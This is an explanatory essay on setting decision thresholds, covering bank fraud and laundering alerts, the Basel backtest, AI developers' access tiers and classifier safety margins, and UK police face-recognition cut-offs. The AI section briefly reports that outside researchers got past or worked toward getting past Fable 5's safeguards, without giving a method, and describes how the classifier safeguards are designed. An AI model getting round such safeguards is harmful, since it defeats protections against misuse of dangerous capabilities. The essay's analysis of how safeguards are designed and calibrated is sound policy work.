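For cards and loans, the last two rows follow from the doctor's formula. An alert is a check, so the review rule applies instead. The bank should open an alert when the chance of reportable activity exceeds 50/5,000, or 1%.

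Cards and loans have the same ratio of costs, so the bank should act when the chance of fraud or default is above 10%. But unusual spending is a fairly good sign of fraud and a poor sign that someone won't repay a loan. Refusing 1,000 applicants who scored 95 would avoid 60 bad loans and save $270,000, but it would also turn away 940 people who would have repaid, at a cost of $470,000.

The bank's legal duties also differ between blocking a card payment and refusing a loan. US law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, so the bank or the shop bears most of the loss from a missed fraud. A declined card payment generally doesn't count as a refusal of credit. But when the bank refuses a loan, it must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. Unusual payments are hardly a reason to expect someone not to repay. The score may also be higher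 for people who regularly send money abroad, which matters because the law bans lenders from discriminating by national origin.

If an investigator finds suspicious activity, the bank generally has 30 days to report it to the government and must not tell the customer about the report. This affects who can review an alert. The cheapest way to review a blocked card payment is to text the customer "Was this you?", which they can answer within seconds. A money launderer would answer yes, so laundering alerts need a trained investigator who can follow money between accounts. Loan applications need someone who can assess income and debts.

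The evidence for recalibrating the score also takes longer to arrive in some uses than in others. Cardholders usually report fraud within weeks, but borrowers may take years to default, and the bank may never find out whether its suspicions of laundering were right.

### Looking just below the line

Banks partly address this lack of evidence with below-the-line sampling, a method for tuning their money-laundering alerts. Investigators normally see only the cases that score above the cut-off, so the bank also has them review a random sample of cases that scored just below it, as if those were alerts.

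Suppose the bank opens an alert at a score of 80 or more. It samples 300 cases from each of the two bands below, with these invented results.

| Score | Cases each quarter | Sampled | Worth reporting | What the bank can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 2,000 | 300 | 9 | About 3% are worth reporting |
| 60–69 | 5,000 | 300 | 0 | Probably fewer than 1% are |

An alert is worth investigating if it has more than a 1% chance of being reportable, so the bank should lower its cut-off to 70. That adds 2,000 investigations a quarter, which cost $100,000 and find about 60 reportable cases, each worth $5,000 to catch. Lowering the cut-off to 60 would probably cost more than it saved, because the sample of alerts scoring 60–69 contained no reportable cases. If it had contained even one, the sample would have been too small to show that the rate was below 1%.

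The bank should also test alerts just above the cut-off. If hardly any alerts scoring between 80 and 84 led to a report, it could consider raising the cut-off. But a cut-off isn't necessarily too low just because more than nine in ten laundering alerts turn up nothing, as banks often complain. If an investigation is worth opening at a 1% chance of finding something, a bank should expect most investigations to find nothing.

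Investigators should not know which cases come from below the line, because they might look less carefully if they expect to find nothing. The method also relies on the score to rank cases well. Launderers who keep their payments small and regular may score 20, and a sample from 70–79 would never include them. The bank should also take a small random sample from the whole range and check how it had scored customers the police later asked about.

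Each group of customers needs a separate sample, because a transfer that is unusual for a student may be routine for an importer. If a bank buys a competitor and applies its own cut-off to the new customers, it won't know what it is missing until it samples their transfers below that cut-off. Even then, it learns only which transfers its investigators consider suspicious, which is not proof of laundering.

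A bank also has to act on the results. In 2018, U.S. Bank agreed to pay more than $600 million over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. According to US authorities, it had limited the number of alerts to match the size of its staff. The bank found in below-the-line tests that many of the sampled transactions were suspicious enough to report, but it stopped the tests instead of hiring enough investigators.

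### A cut-off that works at every bank

Banking also has a cut-off that regulators can apply to very different banks. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has used it since 1996 to judge models of trading losses. Banks don't usually need permission to use a model, but a bank must get its supervisor's approval before using its own model of trading losses to calculate the capital it needs for trading.

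Each day, the model estimates the bank's 99% value at risk, the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. In a backtest, the bank counts its exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The Basel Committee sorts the results into three zones.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the model is right | Chance if exceptions are twice as common as they should be |
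|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.02% | 3.0% |

The probabilities assume that each day is independent. A correct model lands in the red zone only about once in 4,000 tests, so supervisors presume that a model in that zone is faulty. The yellow zone is more ambiguous, and a bank whose model falls there can try to explain its exceptions. In the 1996 version, the capital requirement was normally at least three times the bank's average value at risk. The multiplier rose in steps through the yellow zone and reached four in the red zone.

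The same zones work for a bank that trades government bonds and one that trades oil because both banks count the same event and expect it at the same rate. The bond trader's value at risk might be $2 million and the oil trader's $80 million, but for both, an exception is a loss larger than the bank's own estimate for that day, and it should happen on one day in 100. Each bank's model already accounts for what the bank trades, so the backtest only has to check whether exceptions happen on about 1% of days. The extra capital also adjusts to the stakes because it is a multiple of the bank's own value at risk.

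The test has several weaknesses. A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. The test treats a loss $1 over the estimate the same as a loss $1 billion over it. Exceptions also tend to cluster in a crisis, when many banks' models can fail together. A bank can also stay in the green zone by overestimating its losses every day. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien found in 2002 that the estimates of the six large US banks they studied tended to be too high. Overestimating losses is safer for the public than underestimating them, but it means that a green result doesn't prove that the model is accurate.

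Before the 2008 crisis, a complicated security backed by risky mortgages could get the same AAA rating as a company's bond despite being riskier, and many investors and regulators treated the two as similarly safe. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. There was no annual count of exceptions to reveal the difference in risk early.

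A bank could use the Basel approach for its money-laundering alerts. Instead of giving every branch a cut-off of 80, it could require each branch to choose a cut-off at which fewer than 1% of the cases scoring just below it are worth reporting. One branch might choose 70 and another 85. The 1% would mean the same thing in both, as long as their investigators agreed on what was worth reporting.

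## How leading AI developers vary safeguards by use, user and model

A company that sells access to a general AI model often doesn't know what its customers use the model for or what happens afterwards, whereas a bank that runs the Basel backtest knows what it trades and learns every evening what it lost. The wording of a customer's request may not reveal its purpose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of penetration testing, in which security staff break into a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Their identity and the owner's permission distinguish them from criminals who do much the same things. Similarly, in biology, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes, so their questions can resemble those of someone planning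 an attack.

Developers call capabilities with both beneficial and harmful uses "dual use". No single threshold suits everyone who might ask about them, so developers vary their safeguards based on what they can find out: who the user is, how suspicious the request looks, and what the user has agreed to do with the answer. They also vary safeguards by model, because a stronger model's answer to the same request can do more harm.

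### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

An access tier is a class of approved users for whom a developer loosens or tightens a model's safeguards. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced research on security flaws. Some models refuse requests from approved users less often. OpenAI listed these combinations in late November 2026.

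| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
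| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Suppose a security team with Blue approval upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra. The staff, their work and the systems they protect stay the same, but the team returns to standard safeguards until it gets Red approval. Even the small step from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol has this effect. The exception in the table, for a Blue user whose organisation already has Red approval, does not cover the GPT-6.2 models.

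OpenAI is right to make teams qualify again. It approved them based on what a dishonest or careless member could do with the older model, whereas Astra reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity in September. OpenAI probably also considers how permissive a model is, since GPT-5.6 Cyber is older than GPT-6 Sol but still requires Red. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the first model in the Cyber series mainly to be more permissive, not more capable.

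The permission is also off by default, and someone has to turn it on for each request or project. A company can't use it in products for its own customers, and paying OpenAI more doesn't guarantee it. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Some safeguards may still block a request from a team with Red.

### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic releases its most capable model under two names. Claude Fable is for the general public, and its safeguards divert risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model. Claude Mythos is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed for organisations and people Anthropic has vetted. The current versions date from November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

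Security teams get Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Authorised attacks to test an organisation's defences | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
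| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Vetting lowers the base rate of malicious users. Suppose one in 1,000 members of the public who ask for help with some security task is planning a crime, but only one in 100,000 vetted users is. The odds formula for a new base rate then divides the odds of harm by about 100. A request that would have a 10% chance of being malicious from a member of the public has about a 0.1% chance from a vetted user. Anthropic could therefore allow the request without changing its cut-off for the chance of harm.

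That reasoning fails if a criminal steals a vetted user's account. Anthropic therefore asks applicants for Red Team Access to confirm that they have phishing-resistant logins, devices the organisation controls and background checks on staff. The caps on users also limit how many accounts can be stolen.

Approval for security work does not extend to biology, because Anthropic's programme leaves the biology safeguards in place. Scientists have to apply to a separate programme, and OpenAI also has one for them, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. A security firm that Anthropic trusts to test a power grid therefore faces the same safeguards as any member of the public when it asks about a virus. That seems right, because nobody has checked whether the firm has a laboratory or how it would use one.

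Approval also doesn't cover a firm's work for its clients. The firm needs separate permission for each service, and the rules depend on what the client can do. Clients may receive a finished report from the firm's staff, or use a defensive product that doesn't let them direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which clients can instruct the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says this is because direct access is the riskiest kind. Someone who can only receive a patch has little chance to steer the model towards an attack.

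Unlike OpenAI's Blue, Anthropic's tiers carry over to new models. All three include Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 but differ in the work that the safeguards allow. This follows the use closely, but it relies heavily on the original approval. On one of the company's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A team that Anthropic approved in October could use the stronger model in November without applying again. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, and it may have adjusted the safeguards for the new model, but OpenAI's table makes it much easier to see which permissions don't carry over to a stronger model.

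### Who gets left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) warned in June that these programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic, for example, requires a small penetration-testing firm without recognised credentials to show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. A firm that two excellent testers set up last month would not qualify, even though a mediocre firm with the right paperwork might.

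An earlier version of the programme's page lists grounds for refusal unrelated to an organisation's skill. Anthropic considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, and takes more care with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These worries about misuse are reasonable, but they mean that a defender's country and clients can affect how well it can protect itself, while its attackers may use a model with no safeguards.

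### Widening the safety margin

Most people use Fable without vetting, so Anthropic has to judge them by their requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers examine the conversation. If one triggers, a model from the company's Opus series answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately makes the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026, than for any earlier model.

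Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits some, such as making ransomware. It also blocked "high-risk dual use" requests, such as penetration testing, on Fable 5. It allows many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but blocks a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin. Its classifiers are not supposed to block benign work such as debugging, but sometimes they do.

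The doctor's formula shows when such a margin makes sense. Blocking a request with a 0.1% chance of being harmful is worthwhile if letting a harmful one through is at least 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Anthropic also reduced the loss from each mistaken block by sending the request to Opus instead of refusing it. If the Opus answer is three-quarters as useful as the original model's, a mistaken block loses a quarter as much as a refusal would, so it is worthwhile to block requests about a quarter as likely to be harmful.

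At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate for any one group of users could be very different. If biologists accounted for 4% of sessions and the safeguards triggered in every one, the average could still be below 5%. Anthropic did launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

The effect of the safeguards varied widely between independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have affected more than a third of the questions. The effect was small on a test of longer tasks, where Opus took over the tasks diverted from Fable 5. The pass rate was 22.8% for the tasks Fable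 5 did itself and 22.0% for all tasks.

Some AI researchers objected to the limits. One, quoted by Fortune (2026) the day after launch, thought that concentrating such capabilities "fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress". More accurate classifiers would not answer this objection, because it is about who gets the capability. Others were impressed by the model, including Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school. In a post that did not focus on the restrictions, he judged it considerably better than virtually every other public model.

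The benefit of the margin is harder to measure than its downside. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and did not find one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. This is good evidence that the safeguards as a whole were strong, but it doesn't show how much weaker they would have been with a smaller margin, which Anthropic would need to know to decide how large the margin should be.

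Outside pressure then made the safeguards stricter. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything Fable had done in Amazon's report, which suggests that the extra danger was small. It still trained a stricter classifier, which flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The harm this prevented probably didn't justify the extra false alarms by itself. But Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, and a somewhat overcautious model was more useful to most customers than none.

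### Narrowing it again

In August, Anthropic reported that a new biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks from Fable to Opus, a weaker model, by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Users could now get Fable's help with lab results or schoolwork, but requests for help with professional research in areas such as virology still went to Opus.

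Anthropic updated its cybersecurity safeguards a month later. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than on Fable 5. It also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is not quite the same. Part of the reduction came from letting Fable 5.1 look for flaws in software, which Anthropic had restricted on Fable 5. If a developer stops blocking a type of request, the number of blocks falls even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Neither the 60% nor the 85% comes with a figure for how many harmful requests the new classifiers let through, so customers can't tell from them whether the safeguards became less safe.

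Anthropic also sets the margin by model. It expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek. Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding security flaws but much worse at working out how to exploit them, and Anthropic let it search source code for flaws. The company seems to have based this margin on the model's most dangerous skill rather than its general ability.

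Safeguards can also depend on what other companies' models can do. On Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, and to restrict the rest less. A request it blocked in June could become acceptable in December if a competitor released a better model in between. There is a good argument for this, since blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere inconveniences defenders and hardly slows attackers. But if every developer measures danger against what the others have released, the total danger can keep growing even though each company adds little to it.

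### Rules for what happens to the answer

A classifier can detect a question about a drug dose, but not whether a pharmacist will check the answer. Anthropic handles this with rules that its customers agree to follow. Its *Usage policy update* (August 2025) limited the extra requirements for high-risk uses, such as legal, financial and employment advice, to cases where consumers see the output, and exempted "business to business interactions".

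The old exemption for business customers did not match the stakes very well. For example, a software company might sell a bank a tool that uses Claude to recommend which loan applicants to refuse. The exemption would seem to apply because the seller and the buyer are both businesses, but the applicant who loses a mortgage buys neither Claude nor the tool. In a consumer app, the same recommendation would have required human review and a notice that AI was involved. The best defence of the exemption is that a business customer may have experts who can catch mistakes, but the exemption applied whether or not the customer had any.

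Anthropic has since dropped the distinction. Its current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The policy applies the requirements to anyone who uses Claude to give advice or make decisions about an individual in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it. The individual must also be told that AI was involved.

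| Use of Claude | Review by a qualified person first? |
|---|---|
| Recommending that a bank refuse a loan | Yes |
| Explaining how loans work | No |
| Approving an insurance claim in full | No |
| Approving part of a claim | Yes |
| Applying a bank's fixed income limit to an applicant | No |
| Suggesting whether the police should arrest someone | Not allowed at all |

This matches the stakes much more closely. An insurer that wrongly approves a claim loses its own money, and it can decide how many checks to pay for. If it wrongly refuses a claim, the loss falls on someone who had no say in that decision. Loan approvals are not on the list of favourable decisions that can skip review, presumably because a loan can ruin a borrower who can't repay it.

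The rule about fixed limits is less convincing. It makes sense for Claude, which uses no judgement in applying them, but a badly chosen income limit can lead to thousands of people being wrongly refused without anyone reviewing their cases. The 11 areas also leave gaps. For example, blocking a suspicious payment doesn't clearly fall into any of them, even though it could stop a customer from paying the rent.

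The rules for machines are stricter. If Claude controls a device that gives drugs without a person approving each action, a qualified person must be able to stop the device at any time, and the device must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection. Something other than the model must also enforce dose limits, so a hospital would need its own fixed dose range even if Claude had never made a mistake.

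None of these requirements depends on the model's confidence, its past accuracy or which version of Claude the customer uses, so they are easy to reuse in another hospital or with a later model. But they are difficult to enforce, because Anthropic can't see whether the reviewer read the recommendation or just clicked "approve". For police use, Anthropic's public policy prohibits facial recognition and decisions about arrests, but the company may agree different restrictions with some government customers if it thinks the safeguards are adequate.

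### Danger levels for whole models

Developers define danger levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, for whole models in documents called frontier safety frameworks. The table paraphrases examples from OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and Anthropic's recent policy. OpenAI's entries are for its High level, and all three companies have higher levels than those shown in some areas.

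| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat | Help for groups with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm | Covered by a separate framework |
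| AI research | As useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Two years of progress in one |

The companies set broadly similar thresholds for biology, although Google DeepMind's again depends on expected harm. For AI research, Anthropic's threshold corresponds to a doubling of the pace of progress, while one of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model that tripled the pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but not this OpenAI test, although OpenAI would probably have applied its High safeguards long before then.

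Cybersecurity is the hardest area to compare. OpenAI put Astra at its highest level. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower risk category of its Frontier Compliance Framework, but said the model had the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released. Astra may be more dangerous, or Anthropic's categories may be wider. Anthropic published scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on what looks like the same test, but these don't resolve the question because each company used its own tasks. A government that wanted to treat both models alike would have the same problem as a police force comparing face-matching scores from two vendors.

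The frameworks also determine when a company can reuse safeguards on a new model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had more biology knowledge than Mythos 5 but had not reached the next risk tier, so it kept the same biology safeguards. The company therefore doesn't have to redesign safeguards for every release, but a model can also become considerably more capable within a tier before its safeguards have to change.

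### No common tolerable risk

None of the three frameworks states how likely a catastrophe may be before the company must hold a model back. OpenAI's comes closest by defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no acceptable annual chance of causing it. In aviation, regulators generally expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can apply that limit to any design. The Basel backtest works at different banks because it also sets an acceptable frequency of failure.

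AI developers have a fair excuse for not putting a number on the risk they accept. Aircraft engineers can estimate failure rates from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics. A figure such as one in 100,000 a year could give a false impression of precision, and a company could adjust its assumptions until it met the target. Still, a company that releases a model has accepted some chance of disaster. Without a figure, or at least a range, outsiders can't tell whether two companies disagree about how dangerous their models are or about how much danger is acceptable.

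### The EU code of practice

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires developers to consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research is not a separate category, although it can contribute to loss of control.

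For each risk, a developer must write down acceptance criteria, its rules for deciding whether the risk is low enough to go ahead. These are normally measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must explain why its criteria are appropriate, apply them to each risk and to the overall risk, and take further measures if either is unacceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, which in the code means allowing for the possibility that tests missed some of the model's abilities or that people will get around the safeguards. Anthropic uses the same term for harmless requests that it blocks.

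The code leaves developers to set their own criteria. One developer could tolerate a one in 1,000 chance of a major cyberattack each year and another a one in 100,000 chance, and both could comply if they justified their choices. The code makes developers' reasoning easier to compare, at least for officials who can read the full documents, but it doesn't make the thresholds interchangeable.

It is more specific about reusing an assessment. A developer can do less testing on a new model if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one it has already fully assessed. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm, score more than negligibly higher on relevant capability tests, or have other changes likely to increase the risk. Mythos 5.2 would presumably not qualify for reduced testing on cyberattacks if compared with Mythos 5.1, because its score was almost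 15 percentage points higher.

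## A common minimum or local discretion

An outside authority could set one threshold, or at least a minimum, for every organisation. The EU code of practice instead lets AI developers choose their own criteria. British police use both approaches with face recognition. Police chiefs set a national cut-off for searches of custody photos, while each force chooses its own setting for live cameras in the street.

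### Face searches of the Police National Database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photos taken of people in custody. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, can search these photos and get a list of possible matches. UK forces and agencies run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software commissioned by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photos. The volunteer's photo was in the database for only some searches. The false-match columns show how often a search returned the wrong person when the volunteer's photo was not in the database.

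| Cut-off | True matches found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false positives, and the software ranked the right person first in 91.9% of searches for people who were in the database. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for White women. The people at risk of a false match are those in the database who resemble the person in the picture, and they usually belong to the same ethnic group.

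A strict cut-off also gives unequal results across racial groups. At 0.90, the software found 98% of true matches for Asian volunteers, 91% for White volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

Readers can also use the table to work out what each cut-off implies about how harmful errors are. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 searches are for people in the database.

| Change in cut-off | Correct identifications lost | False matches avoided |
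|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 2 or 3 | 52 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 8 | 12 or 13 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 27 or 28 | 1 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.80 makes sense if a false match is at least a twentieth as bad as a missed one, but raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 makes sense only if a false match is at least about 27 times as bad. Real searches are harder than the test because the real database has about 100 times as many photos and many pictures of suspects are blurry, so both kinds of error are likely to be more common at any given cut-off.

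### One month at a higher cut-off

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher cut-off that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the increase the following month.

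The fall to 14% doesn't show how many good leads investigators lost. In the laboratory's test, even raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of true matches. Most of the results that disappeared may have been false matches, or real pictures may be so poor that many true matches scored below the new cut-off. The council could have found out by checking past searches in which other evidence had confirmed the suspect's identity, and counting how many of those true matches scored between the old and new cut-offs.

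The Home Office defends the system mainly by pointing to the people who check its results. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police treat the result as intelligence rather than evidence. This is a reasonable argument for a fairly low cut-off. If people reject nearly all the false candidates, each one wastes a few minutes of work, while a missed match could leave a rapist free. Forces had also reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

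Critics replied that this record proved little. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) wrote on behalf of the elected officials who oversee police forces that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". Nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a false match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

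The secrecy is harder to defend than the cut-off. According to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026), the Home Office received initial findings in March 2024 and its ministers heard about the bias that October. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in late November 2025. The Home Office and the police chiefs also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what cut-off was in use. The Home Office did publish that the software finds over 99% of true matches at the police's setting. In the test, only cut-offs of about 0.80 or lower did that well, so the police were probably using one of those.

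### What followed in 2026

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account. Some did too little to confirm matches before acting on them, which led to inappropriate action in a few cases. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

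This weakens the Home Office's defence considerably. A low cut-off is safe only if people check the results properly, and the inspectors found that some did not. The searches also seem to be returning possible matches more often than before. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The figure was 56% before the brief increase in the cut-off, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

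The software's replacement is late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to start using it in 2026, but in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) it promises the replacement to forces "from next year". The Home Office describes the new software as highly accurate and free of bias, but the police will still need to choose a new cut-off for its scores.

The government also plans a law that would create an independent watchdog and a binding code of practice, and require independent bias testing. The watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. William Webster, who holds the existing oversight post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked who would decide whether each use is acceptable and how national standards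 would emerge, questions that include who will set the cut-off.

### Suffolk's exception for a terrorist attack

Live facial recognition cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Most forces use a cut-off of 0.64, but Suffolk and Essex chose different software and a cut-off of 0.55, according to PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition*. Suffolk's policy is to stay at or above 0.55 where possible, but the officer in charge can go lower if the case justifies it. The force's example is a search for suspects immediately after a terrorist attack.

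The doctor's formula partly supports this. Missing a terrorist who may attack again is much worse than missing a shoplifter, so the cut-off should be lower. The suspect is also more likely to be nearby than on an ordinary day, so a match at any given score is more likely to be correct.

But a false match may be worse too. In July 2005, the day after failed bombings in London, police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for one of the suspects. Face recognition played no part, but the case shows that a wrong identification can be fatal when officers expect a bomber. Lowering the cut-off would be safer if officers had to make an additional check before confronting anyone. Suffolk's stated exception has no time limit and no limit on how low the cut-off can go. Both would be easy to add in advance, so that an officer would not have to invent them during an emergency.

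### The case for a common minimum

A shared threshold makes organisations easier to compare. If two forces use the same software, database and threshold, a difference in their results probably comes from their pictures or their staff. This works for the Police National Database but not for the live cameras. Suffolk's 0.55 could be stricter than another force's 0.64, because the two numbers come from different software. A common minimum for several products therefore has to limit something like the error rate, as the Basel backtest does for banks.

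A common cut-off is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can read it on a screen. If 43 forces each chose their own setting, each would need to justify it to someone able to judge the justification. Storer (2026) reports in the New Statesman that each force currently decides largely for itself how to buy, test and use AI, and the Home Office told PoliticsHome that it kept no record of live-camera settings. An error limit is harder to enforce than a cut-off, because somebody has to test the software on hundreds of faces, but one laboratory can do that for every force that uses the same product. Inspectors would still have to check how forces use the software, since officers who upload blurred pictures can get bad results at any cut-off.

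The argument that a common minimum would withstand pressure is more complicated. Investigators notice a missing lead, but a false match harms a stranger, so a police chief who keeps a strict cut-off will hear mostly complaints. Outsiders can add to the pressure. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" searches of custody photos. A national rule should protect a chief from such demands, but the stricter national cut-off for the Police National Database lasted a month. Everyone who dislikes a single cut-off can also complain to the same place. The cut-off would withstand pressure better if a body that doesn't run investigations set it, published it and required evidence of lost true matches before lowering it.

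Equal protection is the strongest argument for a common minimum, at least for the police. Suppose two forces each allow an average false positive rate of 1% across all their searches. One serves a mostly White county, where 95% of searches are for White people and 5% are for Black people. The other serves a city, where the shares are 60% and 40%. The laboratory's figures give these results.

| | Average false positives at 0.80 | Cut-off the force could choose | False positives for Black people |
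|---|---|---|---|
| County | 0.3% | 0.80 | 5.5% |
| City | 2.2% | 0.85 | 0.6% |

Both forces follow the same rule, but the rate for Black people is nine times as high in the county, because it runs too few searches for them to affect the average. A national limit for each group would prevent this. It would also protect people who live elsewhere, because each force's searches cover photos from all forces. Bot Mutiny reports that Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch warned of innocent people being arrested over crimes in towns they have never visited. Those people cannot vote for the officials who oversee the force that chose the cut-off.

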